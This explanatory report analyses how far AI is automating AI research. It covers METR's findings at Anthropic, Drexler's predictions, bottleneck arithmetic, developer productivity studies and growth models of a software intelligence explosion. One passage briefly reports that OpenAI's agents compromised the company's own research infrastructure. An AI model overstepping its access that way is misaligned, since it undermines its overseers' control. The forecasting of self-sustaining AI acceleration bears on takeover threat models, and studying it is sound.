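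METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, its conclusion surprised its staff, who had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. That makes it somewhat less likely that they interpreted the hidden evidence wishfully.

The report also confirms the division of labour that Anthropic had described. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, and that AI made few contributions fully autonomously. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, a laboratory can speed up its research substantially while people still fill every important role, as Drexler expected.

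### How the 2019 predictions have fared

Drexler's 2019 account implied that AI would take over research task by task, and that people would move towards setting tasks and judging results. Both expectations have held up well so far. The account also implied that the work would be spread over many specialised tools, and that AI development would remain separate from the resulting products, but these expectations have not held up well.

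Automation has gone further in some tasks than in others. Agents write code and trace faults in training runs with growing success, but do little high-level planning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic switched from human to automated research on a single day, and Anthropic's index rose gradually from close direction to supervision. Drexler's picture suggests separate tools that mature at different times, which fits less well with the finding that OpenAI's agents did more of every category of work in August than in January. When one model fills many roles, automation advances across many tasks at once.

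The prediction about people's role has the strongest support. Anthropic reports that its engineers now need to supply only the goal, not the method, and that one employee had gone about five months without writing any code. In the experiment on weak supervisors, the company considered setting the direction to be people's only meaningful contribution. OpenAI describes its researchers' remaining role in similar terms.

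People still participate in the research as well as guiding it, in Drexler's sense of those words. When an agent at OpenAI needs help halfway through a six-hour task, a person does part of the work and the agent may have to wait. Models have also begun to do some of the judging that Drexler left to people. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can be merged. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

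Drexler's 2019 expectation of many specialised AI systems looks much weaker, and he had partly given it up by 2023. At Anthropic, Claude writes code, reviews it, finds faults in training runs, proposes experiments and grades other Claude models' work. These are still separate services by Drexler's definition, and the agents still depend on compilers, schedulers and other specialised software.

OpenAI's experience in August offers him some support, because it suggests that a research programme need not depend on one model. That month, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 per cent the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of useful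 experiments to run on other models, though the figures don't show whether those experiments were as valuable.

Drexler's separation of development from products has held up worst. He thought of training methods as staying in the laboratory, while products such as translated contracts went to customers. But Anthropic sells Claude Code to customers, and its researchers also use it to build the next Claude. If Anthropic makes the model better at programming because customers will pay for it, the same training run improves its researchers' main tool.

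The remaining difference between laboratories and their customers is mostly that laboratories get new models earlier. METR linked the recent acceleration to internal models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. A laboratory can thus have better research tools than its customers for some months, and may decide never to release a particular model. But any model it withheld would be a general system that could also do the customers' work. A model kept inside the laboratory can still affect other systems, as OpenAI found in July when its agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure.

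## How much faster does research go when only some of its tasks are automated?

Research speeds up by much less than the automated tasks do, because everything else still takes as long as before. This is one reason Anthropic's staff could report gains in their own productivity much larger than the gain in the company's overall pace. The gap depends on how much of the work is still slow and how well people can rearrange their work around the slow parts.

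### The bottleneck rule

Suppose a research team works in cycles of 100 hours. Coding takes 35 hours, waiting for experiments to run takes 30, and other human work, such as planning and interpreting results, takes 35. If an AI tool makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes 3.5 hours. The other 65 hours don't change, so a cycle takes 68.5 hours, and the team works 100/68.5, or about 1.46, times as fast.

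In general, if task i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and AI makes it sᵢ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

The tasks that aren't automated limit how much faster research can go, as Amdahl's law describes. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run step by step limits the gain from adding processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI and treats the novel part of a job as the part that stays slow.

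| What AI speeds up | Hours per cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 times | 68.5 | 1.46 |
| Coding, without limit | 65 | 1.54 |
| All human work, 10 times | 37 | 2.70 |
| All human work, 100 times | 30.7 | 3.26 |
| All human work, without limit | 30 | 3.33 |

Once coding is ten times as fast, further improvements to the coding tool save little time. Doubling coding speed again would save less than 2 hours a cycle, while doubling the speed of the other human work would save 17.5. A laboratory that kept improving the coding tool might wrongly conclude that AI had stopped helping, when little coding time was left to save.

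The rule needs the share of time that coding took before the tool arrived. In a draft on the economics of such savings, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR asks how the answer changes if one measures the share afterwards. If coding takes 35 of the team's 100 hours after the tool has made it ten times as fast, the same work would have taken 350 + 65 = 415 hours without the tool. The gain then appears to be 4.15 times, compared with 1.46 times if coding took 35 of the 100 hours before the tool. But a team that still spends 35 hours coding with the tool is writing ten times as much code as it could by hand in that time, and it would never have written most of that code without the tool.

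### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In a note on how people change their tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half writing four pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. AI then halves the time each pull request takes but doesn't speed up writing documents.

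The work that used to fill her eight-hour day now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 per cent, as the bottleneck rule predicts. But she still works eight hours, so she can now write four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken her twelve hours before, which makes the gain 50 per cent. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41 per cent.

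METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the other two figures, which can be far apart. In another of its examples, where AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the gain in value is 124 per cent and the other two figures are 67 and 200 per cent.

The bottleneck rule therefore gives a minimum only if people spend their time well, and they may not. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Kwa mentions colleagues who generated a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project, which nobody would have drawn by hand.

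Automated work can sometimes replace work that hasn't been automated. A team that used to spend a week arguing about which of five ideas to try could instead write rough versions of all five and test them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, extra code is useless without more of every other input, and Kwa compares the inputs to left and right shoes. When it is high, one input can easily replace another.

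Kwa points out that an elasticity of zero can't explain the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If AI did all the coding instantly, they could at most double their other work, so they would have a use for at most twice as much code. Either extra code can replace some of the other work, or much of the extra code is padding or has little value. Kwa considers padding plausible because developers in METR's first trial of AI tools wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI.

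People can also work on other projects while they wait. If all human work in the invented team becomes ten times as fast, a cycle contains 7 hours of work and 30 of waiting. The team could run five projects at once and finish five cycles every 37 hours, which is 13.5 times its original rate with one project at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a similar argument about computers, Gustafson's law, which considers people using extra processors to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner.

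Running projects in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. It also takes far more computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an argument by Whitfill and Wu that computing power and intellectual labour are complements in frontier experiments. If so, a laboratory can't make up for a shortage of chips with more intellectual labour.

### What happened when software developers got AI tools

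Most of the field evidence comes from ordinary software development. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tasks were in mature projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

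The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the original trial, and they took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and both intervals include zero.

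METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks with the largest gains, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

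Self-reports give much higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

The estimates are higher still for tasks done with AI. An analysis of seven METR staff members' Claude Code sessions (METR, 2026) estimated a time savings factor of 1.5 to 13 on those tasks. Its author believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

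In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

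That figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and rose further as they used it longer.

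The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits on use.

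The company ran into the kind of bottleneck that the rule predicts. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company then shifted towards automated review, which rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Human reviewers also wrote comments less often.

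Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. That is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, from lines of code to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers who used automatic code completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own:

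| Measure | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next.

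An elasticity that low severely limits the gains from automation. Suppose code and the human effort of turning it into pull requests count equally, so output is (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where x is the amount of code and h is the human effort, both starting at 1. If h stays at 1, even an infinite supply of code raises output by only 26 per cent. If another stage of the same kind follows, the gain falls to 10 per cent. People can increase the gain by moving the time they save into the later stages.

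The number of releases may understate the benefit, because a team could put more improvements into each release and publish as often as before. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found that total use of new apps had not increased, although there were more of them.

These studies are only a rough guide to AI research. A research team doesn't need to find customers for an experiment, and can throw away bad code once it has the result. But it often has to wait for the result, and help with coding doesn't shorten that wait. The field studies do support the general rule that a large gain in one task leads to a smaller gain in the final product.

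### Would AI take off gradually?

If AI takes over research one task at a time, research should speed up noticeably before the last task is automated. Several writers had already argued for a gradual takeoff for other reasons. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson repeated his view that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many modest improvements rather than a few enormous ones. He read Drexler's report as making a similar argument about tasks, with separate firms often providing the services.

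Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. Language models are lumpy across tasks, in Hanson's sense, because one model does many of them, but they have improved fairly steadily. Conversely, a single discovery could suddenly improve hundreds of narrow services.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more direct case for gradual change. He argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that this version would already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast, since the economy has never doubled within four years.

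Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until shortly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. His best-known evidence is human evolution. Human brains are built on much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the moon. A modest change in design might similarly take an AI from fairly useful to better than people at nearly everything.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build technology. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped.

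Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon beat programs that had learned from human games. Hanson answered that one large advance is weak evidence of how often large advances happen, just as one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's view of earthquakes in general.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano went through *Takeoff speeds* and argued about it. Christiano wanted to find nearer events on which their forecasts differed. This was difficult, partly because Yudkowsky thought there could be a long period of ordinary progress before the jump.

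So far, the evidence from the laboratories fits Christiano's view better. If METR is right about Anthropic, research there clearly accelerated before AI could do it alone. This acceleration is weaker evidence against a later jump, because the bottleneck rule also predicts a later jump.

Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, and developers automate them one at a time, making each 100 times as fast:

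| Tasks automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 100 |

Automating the first task makes research 11 per cent faster, while automating the tenth makes it almost eleven times as fast, even though the tenth is no greater an achievement. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about a jump even if Hanson is right that AI improves in small steps.

The real jump would probably be less abrupt. AI is likely to take over the last task in pieces, and speed would rise with each piece. Laboratories would also have a strong incentive to get around the task before AI could do it well. If the last task were checking results, they might check only the most important ones, as the software company did with its pull requests. Research would then speed up earlier and jump less at the end, though perhaps with more mistakes. The time needed to run experiments would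 also limit the final speed.

The last task might also never be automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI can do a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. It distinguishes capability, which is that share, from efficiency, which is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power. In the ten-task example with nine tasks automated, making AI ten times more efficient at all nine raises the speed of research only from 9.2 to 9.9 times its speed without AI. Automating half of the remaining task instead raises it to 16.8 times.

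*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent very rapid acceleration if automation advances quickly enough. But it acknowledges that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the rest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which experts estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace within a few years, so that two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 had. Even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month, they put the chance at only 18 per cent.

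### Would the gains spread or concentrate?

Drexler argued in a 2019 report that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. Hanson thought it more likely to be spread across many firms. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he noted that Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but that most scholars today think even unregulated firms would not grow so large.

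Economists explain the size of firms partly by what firms make themselves and what they buy. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson accepted that some AI services might be large for these reasons, but thought Drexler's critics underestimated how much internal structure large systems need.

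AI research involves a lot of work that firms prefer to do in-house. A laboratory has to choose its architecture, data and training method together, and would be reluctant to show a supplier its plans for the next model. It can more easily buy chips or data labelling. The cost of training the best general models also favours large firms. Several firms still compete to build them, so the market is less concentrated than it would be if one project pulled far ahead, but much more concentrated than Hanson's market of specialised services.

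Bottlenecks tend to keep competitors close together. Suppose that, in the invented research team, one laboratory's AI makes human work 10 times as fast and a rival's makes it 100 times as fast. Both still wait 30 hours for experiments, so the rival's research is only about 20 per cent faster, whereas it would be ten times as fast if experiments took no time. An early lead in automation therefore helps most when a laboratory has already removed its other bottlenecks. If computing power is the scarce input, the firms that own most of it benefit instead.

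Faster research also makes a lead in time more valuable. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another, and both then speed up fourfold. If the lead stays at three months, it now represents as much progress as a year did before.

The gains have spread widely among individual developers. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for people who had been less active, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, though managers gained the most. But these developers could all buy much the same tools, whereas a laboratory can't buy a model that a rival keeps for its own researchers.

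## Would fully automated AI research accelerate without limit?

If AI systems did all of a laboratory's research and the laboratory stopped buying chips, each improvement in its software would let the same chips do more research. Each improvement would also use up an idea, and the remaining ideas would tend to be harder to find. Research would speed up or slow down depending on which effect was larger.

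No laboratory had fully automated its research by August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). But economists can estimate what full automation would do by extending a model they already use for research by people.

### The growth model

Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. The usual model of research comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In a simple form, it gives the growth rate of S as

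(dS/dt)/S = a·R·S^(−β)

Here R is research input, the amount of research that people and machines do in a year, and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

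If a fixed human staff does the research, R stays the same while S rises, so growth slows. Full automation changes this because the researchers now run on the software they are improving. R then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S = b·S^(1−β)

where b is another constant. Growth speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1.

Writers on the subject usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In this model r = 1/β, so acceleration requires r to be above 1.

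The threshold also follows from comparing one doubling of S with the next. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the laboratory then has twice as many AI researchers, so it does the research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research and takes about 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, it needs about 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this many months:

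| Doubling of S | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 7th | 36 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 13th | 212 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All 13 together | 807 | 78 | 43 |

Thirteen doublings make software about 8,000 times as efficient. That takes three and a half years with r = 1.2 and 67 years with r = 0.7, so a modest error in r can change the forecast by decades.

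With r = 1.2, an endless series of doublings takes a total of 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. S therefore goes to infinity in a finite time, much as in Yudkowsky's illustrative equation.

No real process could do this. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, and any useful program needs some of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. As software approached such limits, r would fall. Training and testing also take time. By the seventh doubling in the table, the laboratory has only three months to find, train and test an improvement, and a large training run alone can take that long. Better software shortens training, but some delay would remain.

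An infinite S therefore means only that acceleration would continue until something outside the model stopped it. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips and people. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite.

### How high are the returns to research?

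In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a report for Forethought, a research organisation, that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, with no added hardware. Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Such estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial chance that r is above 1, but their ranges also extend below 1.

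The basic method for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, provided both have been steady. For example, if both triple every year, software efficiency doubles once for each doubling of research input, so r is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use roughly these figures. They take a threefold yearly gain in software from a 2024 study of language models, which measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance fell. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But they also list other estimates of software progress, and the choice of estimate makes a large difference to r:

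| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, 2024 study | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 study | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Fully automated research would accelerate strongly if that figure is right, but would soon slow drastically if the lowest figure is right. The growth of research input is also uncertain. If input only doubled each year, a threefold gain in software would give an r of about 1.6.

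Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data behind such estimates are less reliable than most people realise. Some studies measure research input by counting papers, which misses ideas that come from other fields. Others count one laboratory's staff and chips, which leaves out the outside research its staff have read. Either error could bias r upward or downward, depending on how fast the missing research was growing.

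The simple model also treats research as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It therefore estimates separate returns for capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how little computing power it needs to do them).

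An explosion requires the returns for both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, so each task gets less computing power. The paper estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Some human work always remains in this model, but an explosion is possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

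An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress had an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The paper considers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments.

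### Would automated researchers run out of computing power?

The historical estimates of r come from years when laboratories were adding chips as well as staff. If the supply of chips stopped growing, automated researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. Whether this would stop the acceleration depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra computing power. For instance, more careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

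In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and research computing to work out the conditions for an explosion. If this elasticity is above 1, extra labour can largely replace computing power, and an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research input. The threshold is 2 if that share is one half and 3 if it is one third, so the laboratory with r = 1.2 would slow down in either case. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, though automation would presumably change that share.

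If the elasticity is below 1, research input has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory runs. An explosion would then be possible only if software progress could accelerate even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If laboratories responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

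But AI models also grew much larger, so an experiment at close to full size needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. The two measures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion.

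The data are too weak to show which of them is right, with only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI split its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four firms in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments, far more than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

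The higher estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in a different way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it. The difference between 0.89 and 1 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most computing power to find and validate. This supports the second version and is consistent with the trouble automated searches have had applying results from small trials to full-sized models.

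However, the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and neither has become a hard limit on progress. This is good evidence that research does not need raw computing power and labour in fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence that research can do without near-frontier experiments, because the computing power each one requires has also grown.

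Even a real bottleneck could allow a large acceleration. Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, acceleration will last only until computing power runs short, though it knew of no good estimate of how strongly they depend on each other. Davidson discusses this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast with the same chips, at least until ideas became harder to find. The same type of formula gave a maximum gain of only 26 per cent with an elasticity of 0.25, the value that fitted Demirer and colleagues' data on software development.

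A shortage of chips could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Work by Gundlach and colleagues in 2025 suggests that algorithmic progress has mainly helped models trained with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. With T at 10, improving A from 4 to 10 raises C from 40 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 then does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

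But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more chips. If the supply stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what was possible with fixed hardware.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would help more than further analysis of the existing data. Cunningham and colleagues propose one such experiment, in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive. The cheapest alternative they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

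### Was the loop already self-sustaining in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI already helped research enough to sustain an acceleration while people still did part of the work. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Their estimates imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, with training compute held fixed. They take r to be 1, so the next doubling needs twice as much research. For progress to continue at the same pace, a 4.5-point gain must double the laboratory's research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

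The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by less than 50 per cent, but research effort must double for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

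This conclusion depends heavily on the value of r. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent a point, so a 9 per cent gain would be enough. A more believable twofold rise in productivity would come to about 4 per cent a point, which is too little in either case.

The 9 per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and reached four times their starting productivity over the next six, the recent gain would be almost 18 per cent a point. That is above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9 per cent. A better test would need the gain from each successive model, which laboratories have not published.

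Evidence from automated experiments is less favourable to acceleration. METR researchers had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost of the agents' improvements with that of human work. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so another run or a newer model might do better. Still, the results suggest that giving today's agents more computing power is a poor substitute for making them more capable.

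If AI helps with only part of the research, the rest could become a bottleneck and stall the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again until AI also begins to help with the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider acceleration only in narrow capabilities. Models could become extremely good at improving algorithms, and at other work with easily checked answers, without improving as quickly at most economically useful tasks. The loop would still run, because it only needs the abilities that contribute to AI research. This is a mathematical version of Reed's worry about laboratories that raise benchmark scores, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries made this way might eventually help with broader abilities.

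### How fast could a slowing loop be?

If r is below 1, progress cannot keep accelerating with fixed chips, but it could still be very fast for years. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every eight months, and full automation suddenly cuts the next doubling to 0.8 months. With r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The laboratory would still complete eight doublings in about 23 months, compared with 64 months at the old pace.

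Davidson and Houlden therefore treat the initial speed-up from automation separately from r. They also estimate how far software is from its ultimate limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Forethought summarised their conclusions as a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, including progress from additional chips, although software alone would have to produce the compressed progress.

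The estimated distance to the limits is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking various people how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, then having others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed. A wider range would raise the estimated probability of both very dramatic explosions and ones that end sooner.

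Laboratories would also probably keep buying chips. If research input grows in proportion to both software efficiency and the number of chips, software efficiency settles into a steady growth rate even when r is below 1. That rate is r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of the chips. With r = 0.7 and chips growing 3.3-fold a year, software efficiency would rise about 16-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold in the 2024 study. This estimate is certainly too high, because it assumes that a laboratory's chips grow as fast as the world total and that nothing else holds research back. Even so, a loop too weak to sustain itself could greatly increase the benefit of buying chips.

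Better AI can also help pay for those chips, because a more capable model brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power and data for its successor. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop alone would not. They would probably be slower than the software loop, because factories and data centres take time to build and local opposition can stop them. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

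### Would it be slower without a self-improving agent?

These equations have no term for agency. S measures how much AI work the chips can do, R measures how much research gets done, and r measures what the research achieves. Software would improve at the same rate whether the researchers were copies of one self-modifying agent or thousands of bounded services, provided both did the same amount of equally useful research on the same chips.

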